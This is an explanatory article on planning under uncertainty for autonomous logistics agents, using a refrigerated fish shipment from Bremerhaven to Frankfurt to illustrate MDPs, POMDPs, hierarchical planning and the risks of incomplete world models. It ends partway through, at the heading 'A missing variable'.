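# Planning under uncertainty for autonomous logistics agents, and the risk from incomplete models of the environment

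## What is an autonomous logistics agent, and what does its world model contain?

An autonomous logistics agent is software that makes its own decisions about a vehicle, a shipment, a warehouse robot or a stock of goods. Given a goal, such as getting a pallet to a customer by Thursday morning, it selects actions that should achieve it. To do this it needs a world model, which is an internal description of the states things can be in, the actions the agent can take, the effects of those actions, and the outside events that may interfere. A plan that is correct in the model can still go wrong in the real world if a road closes, a compressor fails, or a fact missing from the model turns out to matter. Planning under uncertainty is the field that deals with choosing actions in such conditions.

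In conventional freight operations, a central dispatcher makes these choices. Lorenz, Bemeleit, Herzog and colleagues (2007) objected in *Proactive Knowledge-Based Risk Management* that the dispatcher is far from any sudden trouble and hears of it late. They belonged to Collaborative Research Centre 637, a long-term project at the University of Bremen that the German Research Foundation set up in 2004. Its researchers worked on an alternative in which each truck, container and package has software that makes decisions locally.

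Timm, Knirsch, Kreowski and colleagues (2007), in *Autonomy in Software Systems*, from the same project, require four things of a logistics agent: it sits in an environment, acts autonomously, senses changes and reacts to them. Autonomy comes in degrees. They borrow a test from the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who call an agent autonomous to the extent that its choices depend on its own experience and not on knowledge that the designer built in. They also write the agent down as three functions:

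- perceive: $E \to P$
- next: $L \times P \to L$
- do: $L \to Act$

Here $E$ is the set of states the environment can be in, $P$ is the set of percepts the agent can receive, $L$ is the set of the agent's internal states, and $Act$ is its set of actions. Sensors turn the state of the world into a percept, and the agent uses that percept to update its internal state, then chooses an action based only on that internal state. The world model is part of $L$. The function "do" takes nothing directly from $E$. So if two situations on the road produce the same percepts, an agent that starts from the same internal state will do the same thing in both, even if the right actions differ.

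### The shipment from Bremerhaven to Frankfurt

*Transport Scenario for the Intelligent Container* (Jedermann, Gehrke and colleagues, 2007) describes the transport of one consignment of fish, which needs storage at 1 °C, from the port of Bremerhaven to Frankfurt. A remote-controlled model truck simulated the trip by driving around a demonstration hall, over radio-tag readers that stood for cities and motorway junctions. A second, stationary model represented the "intelligent container", with its sensors and on-board computer. *The Intelligent Container*, an earlier description of the system by Gehrke, Behrens and colleagues, gives this model's scale as 1:8. Two laptops ran the remaining agents.

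The sender fills in a form with the kind of goods, the destination, the sensors the load requires, and a mathematical model for predicting changes in quality. When the form closes, two agents start up for the fish. The supervision agent travels with the cargo, monitors temperature and other conditions, and computes their effect on the cargo. A cheap radio tag on the packaging stores the network address of the computer that last hosted this agent. When the pallet enters a new vehicle, the vehicle's computer reads the tag and fetches the agent. The other agent, the load attendant, stays on one of the laptops and arranges transport.

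It registers the fish with a broker agent, which runs a virtual marketplace for freight and truck capacity. Only two trucks in the scenario have both cooling and online sensor monitoring, one in Osnabrück and one in Frankfurt. The agent for the Frankfurt truck sends no offer because the truck would have to drive too far empty to reach Bremerhaven. The Osnabrück truck, which carries the intelligent container, gets the job after its agent and the load attendant agree on the price and conditions. At loading, the supervision agent detects that the container lacks a humidity sensor the order requires, and sends a warning. The transport operator adds one, and the sensor network integrates it automatically.

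The first route runs via Hannover on the A7 motorway. Shortly after departure, the demonstrators trigger a traffic jam between Bremerhaven and Bremen, and a traffic information service reports it to every registered agent. The truck agent finds that the jam affects its route and requests another. The routing service returns one via Dortmund on the A1, and the driver receives the change on a handheld computer. The demonstrators can also remove the wireless network card, which makes the container's gateway switch to a mobile phone network.

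Then someone presses a test button on a sensor node to simulate a rise in temperature. A short rise has little effect. If the rise lasts, the quality model uses a shelf-life calculation to predict that the fish will drop below the acceptance limit before arrival, and the load attendant receives a warning. By now the truck is on the A1 between Osnabrück and Dortmund. The load attendant estimates the quality of the fish on arrival in Frankfurt, finds it too low and searches for alternatives. The truck in Frankfurt has working refrigeration, but a transfer must not interrupt the cold chain, so the load attendant looks for refrigerated warehouses and chooses one near Kassel, which requires the shortest detour. The fish goes into cold storage there. This time the agent for the Frankfurt truck makes an offer, and the fish reaches Frankfurt on time and in acceptable condition. The first truck's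 agent, which has received the reason for the detour, schedules maintenance.

The demonstration is modest evidence, and Jedermann and colleagues themselves call the scenario "rather simple". It shows that agents from several institutes could exchange messages and arrive at a sensible new plan. But the people who built the agents also chose the disturbances, and the agents already had a suitable message and response for each one. Jedermann and colleagues report no failure rate, no costs and no comparison with a human dispatcher. People also had more to do than the project's ambitions suggest. In the 2007 version, somebody still had to fetch a humidity sensor. RFID Journal's *Bremen Researchers Developing Intelligent Containers* (2006) had given the ultimate objective as a system that makes and carries out decisions without human involvement, and Gehrke and colleagues wrote that, once the order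 was in, humans need only tranship the load.

### World model, plan and policy

No single agent in the demonstration held a description of everything. Each had the piece that its job called for.

| Agent | Acts for | What its world model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision agent | the fish, inside the container | sensor readings, the recommended temperature, a model of how the fish loses quality |
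| Load attendant | the fish, as a customer for transport | location, destination, technical requirements, refrigerated warehouses |
| Truck agent | the truck | its route, its cooling and monitoring equipment, traffic reports |
| Routing service | all trucks | the road network and current traffic |
| Broker | freight and trucks alike | registered loads and trucks, with the features that their agents disclosed |

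The agents' models leave out a good deal. For instance, Jedermann and colleagues mention no limits on the driver's working hours and no queue at the Kassel loading dock. Such omissions are not in themselves defects, because a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Zhu gives the example of a model of the atmosphere used for weather forecasting, and adds that different models may describe different parts of the world at different levels of detail. Zhu is discussing models that software learns from data, whereas engineers supplied the Bremen agents' models, but the point holds for both.

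The usual mathematical form for all this is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which the agent may not see in full. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and chance then picks the next state, with odds that depend on the present state and the action:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e)$$

The letter $e$ stands for the particular environment, such as a specific road network, and the sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". For the fish, the state would include the temperature in the middle of the pallet, while the observation might be a reading taken near the container wall. Each step also earns a reward, and the agent's task is to maximize the expected total. If the agent sees the whole state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, outcome probabilities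 and rewards, and in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal. Load at Bremerhaven, take the A7 via Hannover, unload at Frankfurt. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may find itself in. Zhu defines it as a mapping from the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far, together with the task $g$, to a probability distribution over actions:

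$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

In a known environment with a fully visible state, the agent can choose its actions from the current state alone, without the history. Unlike the plan for the fish, a policy covers traffic jams: the agent takes the A7 if it is clear, takes the A1 if there is a jam on the way, and drives to the nearest cold store if the fish is about to spoil.

The Bremen truck agent had a plan and requested another when the jam appeared, which is replanning. Strictly speaking, the whole program, including replanning, is also a policy, since it produces some action after every history. The practical difference is that an explicit policy specifies the response to the jam before the truck leaves the port, whereas a replanning agent computes it on the road, with fresher information but less time.

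In theory, a sufficiently versatile agent appears to need a world model, not just well-learned reactions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it pursues a large and varied set of goals, fully observes the environment, and never falls too far short of the best achievable performance. An outsider can recover that model from the agent's choices under different goals. If the agent can achieve every goal of depth $n$, where depth measures how far ahead the goal requires it to reason, the bound on the recovered model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to settings closer to a real road network. These theorems don't cover a controller that only ever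 drives one route. A freight agent that can handle many destinations and cargoes probably has a world model, even if nobody wrote it down, and that model can be wrong.

### Abstraction and incomplete knowledge

Lorenz and colleagues explain why a logistics agent's model will normally be incomplete. In a simple, static world, an agent can hold a complete model and calculate definite plans. As the world grows more complex, the model must become more abstract and leave out more detail. The agent's knowledge is then incomplete, which they count as a source of risk. The world also keeps changing while the agent carries out its plan, so the agent has to observe the processes around it and extrapolate them. Planning therefore depends on an accurate model of things and of the processes that the agent can "trigger, observe or endure".

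All of these occur in the fish shipment. The truck agent triggers a drive to Kassel. It observes the jam building up near Bremen, which it did not cause but can avoid. Once the fish is warm, it decays, and no message from the load attendant will reverse that.

World models tend to be abstract because each yes-or-no fact they include doubles the number of possible states. Ten such facts give 1,024 states, and 30 give more than a billion. An agent that tracked each crate, valve and road sign between Bremerhaven and Frankfurt would not finish planning in time to deliver fresh fish.

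The harm from an incomplete world model depends partly on what the agent can do for itself. Lorenz and colleagues contrast a self-steering trolley on a factory floor with a single parcel. The trolley has all the actuators it needs, so its uncertainty comes only from imprecise control or mechanical failure. The parcel has no actuators, so its agent can choose an action and still be unsure whether anyone will carry it out. The load attendant is in the same position as the parcel because every move it selects, from the first truck to the warehouse in Kassel, depends on another agent agreeing.

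The claim that more abstract models are riskier rests on argument rather than measurement, and it needs a qualification. An omission is harmful only when the missing fact, condition, effect or event matters to the outcome. Leaving out the colour of the truck does no harm. But someone has to judge what matters before the journey, usually with the same limited knowledge that went into the model. The economist Frank Knight made a related point in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Scientific laws never hold exactly in any particular case because they leave elements out, but they are still useful because people know how to allow for their incompleteness. A logistics agent can make such allowances only if someone builds in that knowledge.

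The Bremen group had not solved extrapolation either. Their risk-management design was meant to combine a local model, planning, prediction, ratings of certainty and an evaluation of risk, but Lorenz and colleagues admit that it could assess the present situation but not yet predict future states of the world. The demonstration with the fish did include prediction, but only of the loss of quality in the cargo.

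### Risk, and odds that nobody knows

Lorenz and colleagues define risk as the possibility that "differences" of some kind keep the outcome from matching the system's goals. The definition is loose, but it ties risk to those goals. For example, a six-hour delay may ruin a load of fish but not affect a load of gravel, so the same traffic jam can be a serious risk for one agent and hardly any for another. The definition also covers favorable differences, such as a shipment that costs less than its target. Most engineers, as Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge, use "risk" only for harmful differences, and these are the ones an agent has to guard against.

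They defined risk as departure from a goal because that splits into time, cost and quality, and an agent can put a number on each. They rejected defining it as the possibility of a wrong decision, because nobody can judge the decision until the shipment is over and things also go wrong between decisions. They also rejected defining it as a mere lack of information, because that reduces risk to a probability distribution and leaves out the delay, the extra cost and the damaged goods.

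They divide risk by origin into external, internal and information risk. External risk comes from events that occur independently of the autonomous processes, like the jam near Bremen. Internal risk comes from the reasoning within one agent or from the interaction of several. As a hypothetical example, two load attendants might each send a truck to Kassel for the last free bay. Information risk arises when the available information is inconsistent, contradictory, fuzzy, incomplete or unreliable, as it would have been if the container had left without its humidity sensor. These categories overlap in practice. A broken compressor is an external event, but if the temperature sensor has also failed, the load attendant receives no warning, and both the breakdown and the missing information contribute to the loss.

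Knight thought that everyday talk of risk mixed up two things, so he reserved "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a haulier's records show 20 refrigeration failures in 1,000 comparable trips. The haulier can then put the chance of a failure at about 2 per cent, and can insure against it or weigh it against the price of a better truck. There is no such record for a warehouse that is handling fish for the first time, under a procedure introduced last week. In Knight's view, the measurable kind is in effect no uncertainty at all, and it "does not preclude perfect planning". Lorenz and colleagues cite his distinction as the standard approach in economics, but their own definition covers both kinds, so an agent can face a risk in their sense without having a probability for it.

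This distinction matters for planning because a Markov decision process requires a probability for every outcome of every action in every state, and so treats all uncertainty about the future as Knight's measurable kind. Where records are thin, those probabilities are guesses. An event that the modeller left out has no probability in the model, so the agent plans as if it could never happen.

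## How does the agent turn an abstract model into a plan?

The oldest planning methods leave probability out altogether. Classical planning, which goes back to the 1960s, treats a state of the world as a list of facts and an action as a rule for changing the list. Its best-known program is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Three STRIPS-style actions are enough to describe the fish shipment:

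| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| drive from $x$ to $y$ | the truck is at $x$; a road connects $x$ and $y$ | the truck is at $y$ and no longer at $x$ |
| load at $x$ | the truck and the fish are at $x$ | the fish is in the truck and no longer at $x$ |
| unload at $x$ | the fish is in the truck; the truck is at $x$ | the fish is at $x$ and no longer in the truck |

Preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can take an action. Effects are the facts that the action makes true or false. If $s$ is the set of facts that currently hold, action $a$ is possible when all its preconditions are in $s$, and it leads to the state

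$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where $\text{add}(a)$ contains the facts that become true and $\text{del}(a)$ the facts that stop being true.

The truck starts in Osnabrück, the fish is in Bremerhaven, and the goal is to have the fish in Frankfurt. A planner can begin with the starting state, work out which actions are possible, compute the state each would lead to, and repeat this until it reaches a state that contains the goal. At first the truck can only drive, because the fish is in another city. Once it reaches Bremerhaven, it can load the fish. The search ends with a plan of four steps: drive to Bremerhaven, load, drive to Frankfurt, unload.

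This is easy with one truck and one load. With ten places, the truck can be in ten positions and the load in eleven (any of the places, or inside the truck), so there are 110 states. With five trucks and 20 loads there are $10^5 \times 15^{20}$ states, or about $3 \times 10^{28}$. No computer can list them all, so practical planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and look at the most promising ones first.

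### What a classical planner assumes

Jedermann, Antûnez Congil and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamic Decision Making on Embedded Platforms in Transport Logistics*, quote the computer scientist Martha Pollack on the environments that planners like STRIPS can handle: "fully observable, deterministic, finite, static, and discrete". For the fish, these words have the following meanings:

- Fully observable: the agent knows every fact about the current state, including whether the refrigeration works.
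- Deterministic: each action has exactly one result, so a truck that sets off for Frankfurt gets there.
- Finite: the number of states and actions is limited.
- Static: nothing changes unless the agent acts. No traffic jam builds up, and the fish doesn't decay.
- Discrete: the world moves in jumps between separate states. The truck is in Bremen or in Hannover, never 40 km down the motorway.

*Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a recent textbook, also lists a single actor, no simultaneous actions and no explicit time as conditions. The Bremen demonstration violated most of these conditions in one trip. The traffic jam came from outside the system, the fish lost quality gradually, and the agent for the Frankfurt truck could ignore the job.

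The lack of explicit time is a particular problem in freight. A plan via Hannover and a plan via Dortmund both end with the fish in Frankfurt, so a classical planner cannot rank them until someone attaches a duration or a cost to each drive. Planners can relax any of these assumptions, but doing so makes the search harder. Jedermann and colleagues wrote in 2007 that many approaches dealt with one restriction or another, but none could remove them all.

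### Adding probabilities: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process allows an action to have several possible results. In symbols, its parts are the states $S$, the actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward $R(s,a)$ for taking that action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The best policy follows from the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

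$$V(s) = \max_{a} \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it always chooses the best action. $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for an action. The sum adds the values of all the states the action might lead to, each weighted by its probability. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, although it can be 1 for a trip that ends the same day. The maximum selects the action with the highest total. Since the value of each state depends on the values of the states that may follow, an action with a high immediate reward can still have a lower total than another because of where it leaves the truck.

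Suppose, with invented figures, that the fish can travel by two routes. The A7 takes 5 hours when clear and 8 hours when congested, and the probability of congestion is 0.2. The A1 always takes 5.5 hours. If the planner uses the likeliest duration for each road, the A7 takes 5 hours and wins. A Markov decision process with a reward of minus one for every hour on the road takes both outcomes into account. The mean duration on the A7 is

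$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 8 = 5.6 \text{ hours}$$

so it selects the A1, which is six minutes faster on average. The choice depends on the probability of congestion and would flip if that fell below one in six.

The most likely duration is misleading here because congestion can add three hours to the trip and nothing can shorten it by three hours. A modeller could give the classical planner the mean duration instead, which would be enough in this example, but not when the agent cares about something other than the total number of hours. Suppose the customer pays in full for fish that arrives within 7 hours and nothing for later deliveries. An agent that takes the A7 then loses the payment one time in five, while an agent that takes the A1 never does. If the limit is 5.25 hours, the A7 is the better choice, since the fish arrives on time four times in five by that road and always too late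 by the A1. The mean durations are the same under both limits, so a planner that has only the means cannot distinguish these cases.

Means also hide the fact that a truck can change its route on the way. Suppose both routes share the first hour, as far as Bremen, where the agent receives a reliable traffic report. From there the A7 takes 4 hours if clear or 7 if congested, and the A1 takes 4.5. The agent can solve the Bellman equation backwards from Frankfurt:

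- In Bremen with the A7 clear, the best choice is the A7, with a value of −4.
- In Bremen with the A7 congested, the best choice is the A1, with a value of −4.5.
- In Bremerhaven, the value is $-1 + 0.8 \times (-4) + 0.2 \times (-4.5) = -5.1$.

The policy "go to Bremen, then take the A7 unless it is congested" takes 5.1 hours on average, less than either fixed route. A planner given only mean durations would compare 4.6 hours on the A7 with 4.5 on the A1 and always take the A1.

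For larger problems, the Wikipedia article *Automated planning and scheduling* mentions two standard methods, value iteration and policy iteration. Value iteration starts with a guess for the value of each state, such as zero, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation until the values settle. Policy iteration starts with a complete policy, evaluates it, changes any action it can improve, and repeats. The basic forms of both methods repeatedly go through every state, so neither is practical for the network with $3 \times 10^{28}$ states. The Markov decision process describes freight better than classical planning does, but it needs even more computing time, which is already short.

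### When the agent cannot see the state

Inside a refrigerated container, the agent often doesn't know which state it is in. Jedermann and colleagues cite measured temperature differences of 5 °C or more along the length of a container. In their simulations, such differences could make the goods' remaining quality vary by more than 50 per cent by the end of the trip. A reading from one end of the container is therefore weak evidence about the fish at the other end.

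In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent handles this with a belief state, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it replaces its old belief $b$ with a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum is the probability that the world is now in $s'$, before the agent accounts for the observation. $O(o \mid s',a)$ is the probability of the observation if the world is now in $s'$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

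Take the earlier invented figure of a refrigeration failure on 2 per cent of trips, and suppose that a temperature alarm goes off in 90 per cent of trips with a failure and in 5 per cent of the others, perhaps because someone opened the door. After an alarm, the probability of a failure is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

After one alarm, a failure is much more likely than before, but the alarm is still probably false. A second alarm from an independent sensor with the same error rates raises the probability of a failure to about 87 per cent. Under a sensible policy, the agent might ask the driver to check the unit after one alarm and divert to a cold store after two. The Bellman equation still applies if belief states replace ordinary states. But there are infinitely many belief states, even when the refrigeration can only be working or broken,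 because the probability of a failure can be any number between 0 and 1.

A belief state also requires a single number for each probability, which the agent may not have. *A Method for Planning Given Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Mansell, 2013), which dates from 1993, describes a planner called U-Plan that uses intervals instead. U-Plan calculates them with Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets part of the belief remain uncommitted. Suppose the evidence assigns 0.5 to a clear A7 and 0.1 to congestion, and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The support for congestion is then 0.1, its plausibility is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the gap between them measures how much the agent doesn't know.

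U-Plan makes a plan for the best-supported possible world and tests whether all or part of that plan would work in the others. Then it merges the results into a tree, with an action for gathering information wherever the plans diverge. Mansell claims that this usually takes less time than making a separate plan for each possible world. His test problem was air combat, so the claim may not carry over to freight. U-Plan also saves time by settling strategy before tactics.

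### Planning at two levels of detail

A delivery involves large decisions, like which truck to hire, and small ones, like when to start cooling the container. A planner that treats them alike will spend much of its time working out details for trucks it will reject. Hierarchical planning solves a coarse version of the problem first and then fills in the details. Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, did this with ABSTRIPS, a modification of STRIPS, and reported significant increases in problem-solving power.

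ABSTRIPS builds its abstract model by ignoring some preconditions. Suppose the detailed "load" action requires the truck to be at the port and the container to have a humidity sensor and an internal temperature of 1 °C. The abstract version requires only that the truck be at the port. The planner quickly finds an abstract plan to load, drive and unload. This plan is incomplete because, in the detailed model, the container is still warm and has no humidity sensor. The planner treats each gap in the plan as a small planning problem and inserts the missing actions, such as fitting the sensor and cooling the container.

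Bacchus and Yang give a simple model of how much work hierarchical planning saves in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. Let $b$ be the number of actions to choose from at each step. Direct search for a plan of $\ell$ steps takes work proportional to $b^{\ell}$. If each abstract step becomes $k$ detailed steps, filling one gap takes work proportional to $b^k$. In an invented example with five possible actions and nine steps, direct search considers up to $5^9$ sequences, or nearly two million. A planner with two levels can first find three abstract steps by considering up to $5^3 = 125$ sequences, then fill three gaps by considering up to 125 for each, for a total of 500.

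Hierarchical planning reduces the search only if the planner can fill the gaps separately. For instance, a rest break may keep the driver within the working-hours limit but leave too little time for the fish to arrive fresh. The planner then has to solve both problems together. With three steps in each gap, the number of sequences to search for the pair rises from 250 to $5^6 = 15{,}625$. If enough gaps interact like this, hierarchical planning is no better than direct search.

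### The downward refinement property

An abstract plan is only useful if the planner can fill in the details. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) names a property that guarantees this. A hierarchy has it if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can turn every abstract plan into a detailed one without looking for a different abstract plan.

In the fish shipment, an abstract model can safely ignore the humidity sensor as long as somebody can always fit one at loading, as the transport operator did. But if the model ignores refrigeration, the planner may choose an ordinary truck parked in Bremerhaven. No action in the detailed model turns an ordinary truck into a refrigerated one, so the planner has to discard the plan and start again. A reasonable rule of thumb is to leave out conditions that the agent can bring about later without disturbing the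 rest of the plan, and to keep the ones it cannot change.

Bacchus and Yang also provide a test that depends only on how the modeller has written the actions. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. A hierarchy that passes is guaranteed to have the property, but one that fails may still have it.

Bacchus and Yang call the downward refinement property a strong requirement that hierarchies do not often meet in practice, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) also describes it as rare in actual planning domains. Bacchus and Yang therefore asked what happens when the planner can refine a given plan to the next level only with probability $p$. The downward refinement property is the case $p = 1$.

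Suppose each plan has $B$ possible refinements at the next level. On average, $Bp$ of them can be refined further. If $Bp$ is 1 or less (and $p$ is below 1), chains of refinable plans almost surely die out once the hierarchy is deep enough. With $B = 3$ and $p = 0.3$, the average is 0.9, and nearly every refinable plan at the top of a deep hierarchy fails to lead to a detailed solution. With $p = 0.5$, the average is 1.5, and about three-quarters of the chains that start from a refinable plan continue however many levels there are. Bacchus and Yang assume that at least one route to a detailed solution exists, so the search eventually succeeds, though it may have to backtrack many times first.

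Their experiments with ABSTRIPS and another planner, AbTweak, are consistent with this. Abstraction made the search more efficient only when the planner could refine most abstract plans. In other hierarchies it sometimes made planning slower. *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* gives the same explanation for such slowdowns. Leaving out detail is therefore risky even when computing time is the only concern, because a poor choice of what to omit can add more computing time than it saves.

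More recent work tries to obtain the guarantee by relating the two models more strictly. The modeller links each abstract action to a small program of detailed actions, and each abstract fact to a condition in the detailed model. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) defines the abstraction as sound if every situation that the detailed model allows has a counterpart in the abstract model that behaves in the same way under these links. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) explains that if the abstraction is sound and an abstract plan reaches its goal, the planner can fill in the details of its actions one at a time, in any of the ways the links permit, without backtracking. The worked example is a shipment that the carrier must unload and get signed for.

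The guarantee has two limits. First, the planner may be unable to complete the detailed plan this way if it lacks complete information at the detailed level, as a truck on the road usually does. Second, soundness is a relation between two models, so if neither includes traffic jams, the truck can still arrive three hours late even when the abstraction is sound.

Mansell argues for hierarchical planning on grounds of stability rather than speed. He expects the details of the world to change during planning while the more abstract facts stay much the same, so an agent may have to revise its tactics but can keep its strategy. This is plausible for a closed loading bay or a short queue. It fits the fish shipment less well, because one faulty refrigeration unit changed the truck, the route and the number of stops.

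In a simulation by Jedermann and colleagues in Bremen, two agents divided the work of planning a route for a truck that had to deliver perishable goods to twelve customers, who could be visited in about 479 million different orders. A remote agent with access to traffic data proposed a short round trip. The truck's own agent, which knew the remaining shelf life of each item, decided where to join the trip and in which direction to drive, so it had at most 24 options to compare at the first decision. After each delivery, the truck's agent could request a new proposal.

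In 402 of 600 runs, the truck delivered as many items before they expired as it would have on the best possible route, and the goods kept about 93 per cent of the shelf life they would have had on that route. In the other 198 runs, it lost more packages than necessary. Some of these losses probably occurred because the remote agent had no information about the cargo and proposed trips by driving time, so the truck could only choose among variations on a trip that ignored shelf life. Jedermann and colleagues suggest that the truck should detect such cases and ask for more proposals.

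### A planner, a scheduler and a controller

Even a detailed plan only describes what should happen. Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020) distinguish the descriptive models that planners use, which specify what an action may bring about, from the operational models that agents need to carry it out. "Drive to Kassel" is one line in a descriptive model, while an operational model covers how to make the drive, including how to react to events on the way. An agent that plans and acts has typically needed both.

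*Planning for Autonomous Decision-Making in a Logistic Scenario* (Lorenz, Ober-Blöbaum and Herzog, 2007) proposes a logistics agent that combines a classical planner, a probabilistic scheduler and a controller above them. The combination makes sense because a classical planner can find a sequence of actions but cannot represent a 20 per cent chance of congestion, while a probabilistic method can use that figure but cannot examine every state of a freight network. If the planner first narrows the choice to a few candidate plans, the scheduler only needs to deal with the uncertainty in those.

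For the fish, the planner could produce one plan via Hannover and another via Dortmund. The scheduler would attach the possible durations to each drive and find that the A7 plan has a 20 per cent chance of missing a seven-hour limit. The controller would then decide whether to accept the A1 plan, request more plans or stop deliberating because the truck has to leave. If a traffic report arrived later, the controller would also decide whether it justified replanning.

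Wagner and Lesser (1999), in *Design-to-Criteria Scheduling*, describe a scheduler that could fill the middle position. It respects hard limits on time and resources and takes account of softer constraints, such as commitments to other agents. Since the number of possible schedules grows exponentially, they designed it to produce a schedule fast enough for an agent to use while events are still unfolding. Jedermann and colleagues in the Bremen group cite a later article in this line of research, by Wagner and Lesser with Anita Raja, on agents that reason about uncertainty.

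An agent on a truck faces less time pressure than many robots because, as Jedermann and colleagues point out, logistics planning usually allows hours or days. In 2007, hardware was the tighter limit. Their test computer was the size of a credit card, with a 400 MHz processor and 32 megabytes of memory, and they considered such devices unsuitable for full planning and deliberation. Limited hardware is a reason to have a controller that rations computing effort, though a much weaker one with today's processors.

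The evidence for the three-part design is thin. Jedermann and colleagues call it a potential solution for logistics, but they tested only a simple route planner, so the 600 runs don't show how well the design works. Ober-Blöbaum continued with a diploma thesis on hybrid decision-making for logistics agents. Lorenz advised the thesis, which is listed under 2008 on the *Publications* page of PlaSMA, the group's simulation system.

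Later work has also dealt with the division between choosing actions and handling their uncertain costs. Nabakowski (2025) notes in *Replanning in Risk Aware HTN Planning* that hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones, traditionally assumes that the cost of each task is certain. Newer versions rank plans by how much risk the agent is willing to accept. *Risk-aware scheduling throughout planning and execution* instead lets the user give the planner a limit on the probability of missing a deadline, together with the goals, because minimising risk leads to overly cautious schedules. If the limit on the probability of arriving after seven hours is 5 per cent, the A1 plan passes and the A7 plan fails, but if it is raised to 25 per cent, both pass and the agent can choose between them on price.

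## Why does leaving things out of the model create risk?

A limit on the probability of a late delivery protects the customer only if the model includes the causes of delay. How a plan fails and whether the agent gets any warning depend on what the model leaves out.

A model may leave out a precondition or effect of an action, a variable that describes the state, or an exogenous event (a change that the agent did not cause). It may also lack the current value of a fact that it does include. The details and figures in the fish shipment examples below are invented.

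### A missing precondition

Suppose the load attendant's model allows a truck to unload at the Kassel warehouse whenever the truck is there, but the warehouse accepts fresh fish only with a booking. The planner finds a route to Kassel, but the plan has no step for making a booking because the model doesn't require one. The warehouse turns the truck away when it arrives, and by then the fish has been warming for another two hours.

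The modeller can add the booking rule, but other conditions remain. The dock must be free, the forklift must work, and the driver must have the right papers. However long the list gets, somebody can think of another condition. This is the qualification problem, which the computer scientist John McCarthy identified in 1977. For example, someone who wants to cross a river in a rowboat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other.

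Each condition may be so likely to hold that it hardly seems worth including. But suppose a delivery depends on 50 unstated conditions, and each holds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them hold is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so the delivery fails about four times in ten, although the model contains no way for it to fail.

McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a form of reasoning in which the agent assumes that nothing prevents an action unless its facts imply otherwise. *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (McCarthy, 2001) applies it to a plan to fly from Glasgow to Moscow. At first the agent can show that the traveller will arrive. When McCarthy adds the fact that the traveller has lost the ticket, the agent can no longer show this, even though the earlier facts are unchanged. In ordinary logic, an extra fact never cancels a conclusion. Circumscription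 makes it easier for the agent to give up a plan once it learns of an obstacle. It doesn't help the agent learn of the obstacle, so a traveller who hasn't noticed that the ticket is missing still goes to the airport.

### A missing effect

The truck stops in Hannover to unload other goods, and the open doors let the fish warm up from 1 °C to 4 °C. In the model, unloading only changes the location of the goods, so "the fish is at 1 °C" stays in the model after it stops being true. Any later step that requires cold fish still looks possible. Just as a modeller cannot list every precondition of every action, they cannot list every consequence, which researchers call the ramification problem.

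An effect left out of the model can also harm something that isn't part of the goal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses the term "negative side effects" for undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when an agent operates in the open world. One of its examples is a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians. If the model rewards only a short travel time, driving this way is the car's best option. In freight, a refrigerated truck carrying fish might park overnight beside a block of flats with its cooling unit running. The noise could disturb residents, but the agent would still rate the trip a success if the fish arrived cold and on time.

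Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether the agent can observe them. They consider side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task relatively easy to identify. Those that don't interfere with the task are harder to find at design time. An agent may observe such an effect without recognising it as harmful. For example, a robot can detect a scratch it made on a wall but have no information that people object to scratches. Testing may also miss the problem, because the agent may end up working somewhere different from where engineers tested it. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a hazard the designers discovered only after selling the product in Asia.

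Leaving out an action's helpful effects can make an agent wait when it has a good action available. In Boston, seagulls that wouldn't move stopped self-driving cars because the cars' software lacked the information that edging forward startles birds. Engineers later added it.

### A missing variable

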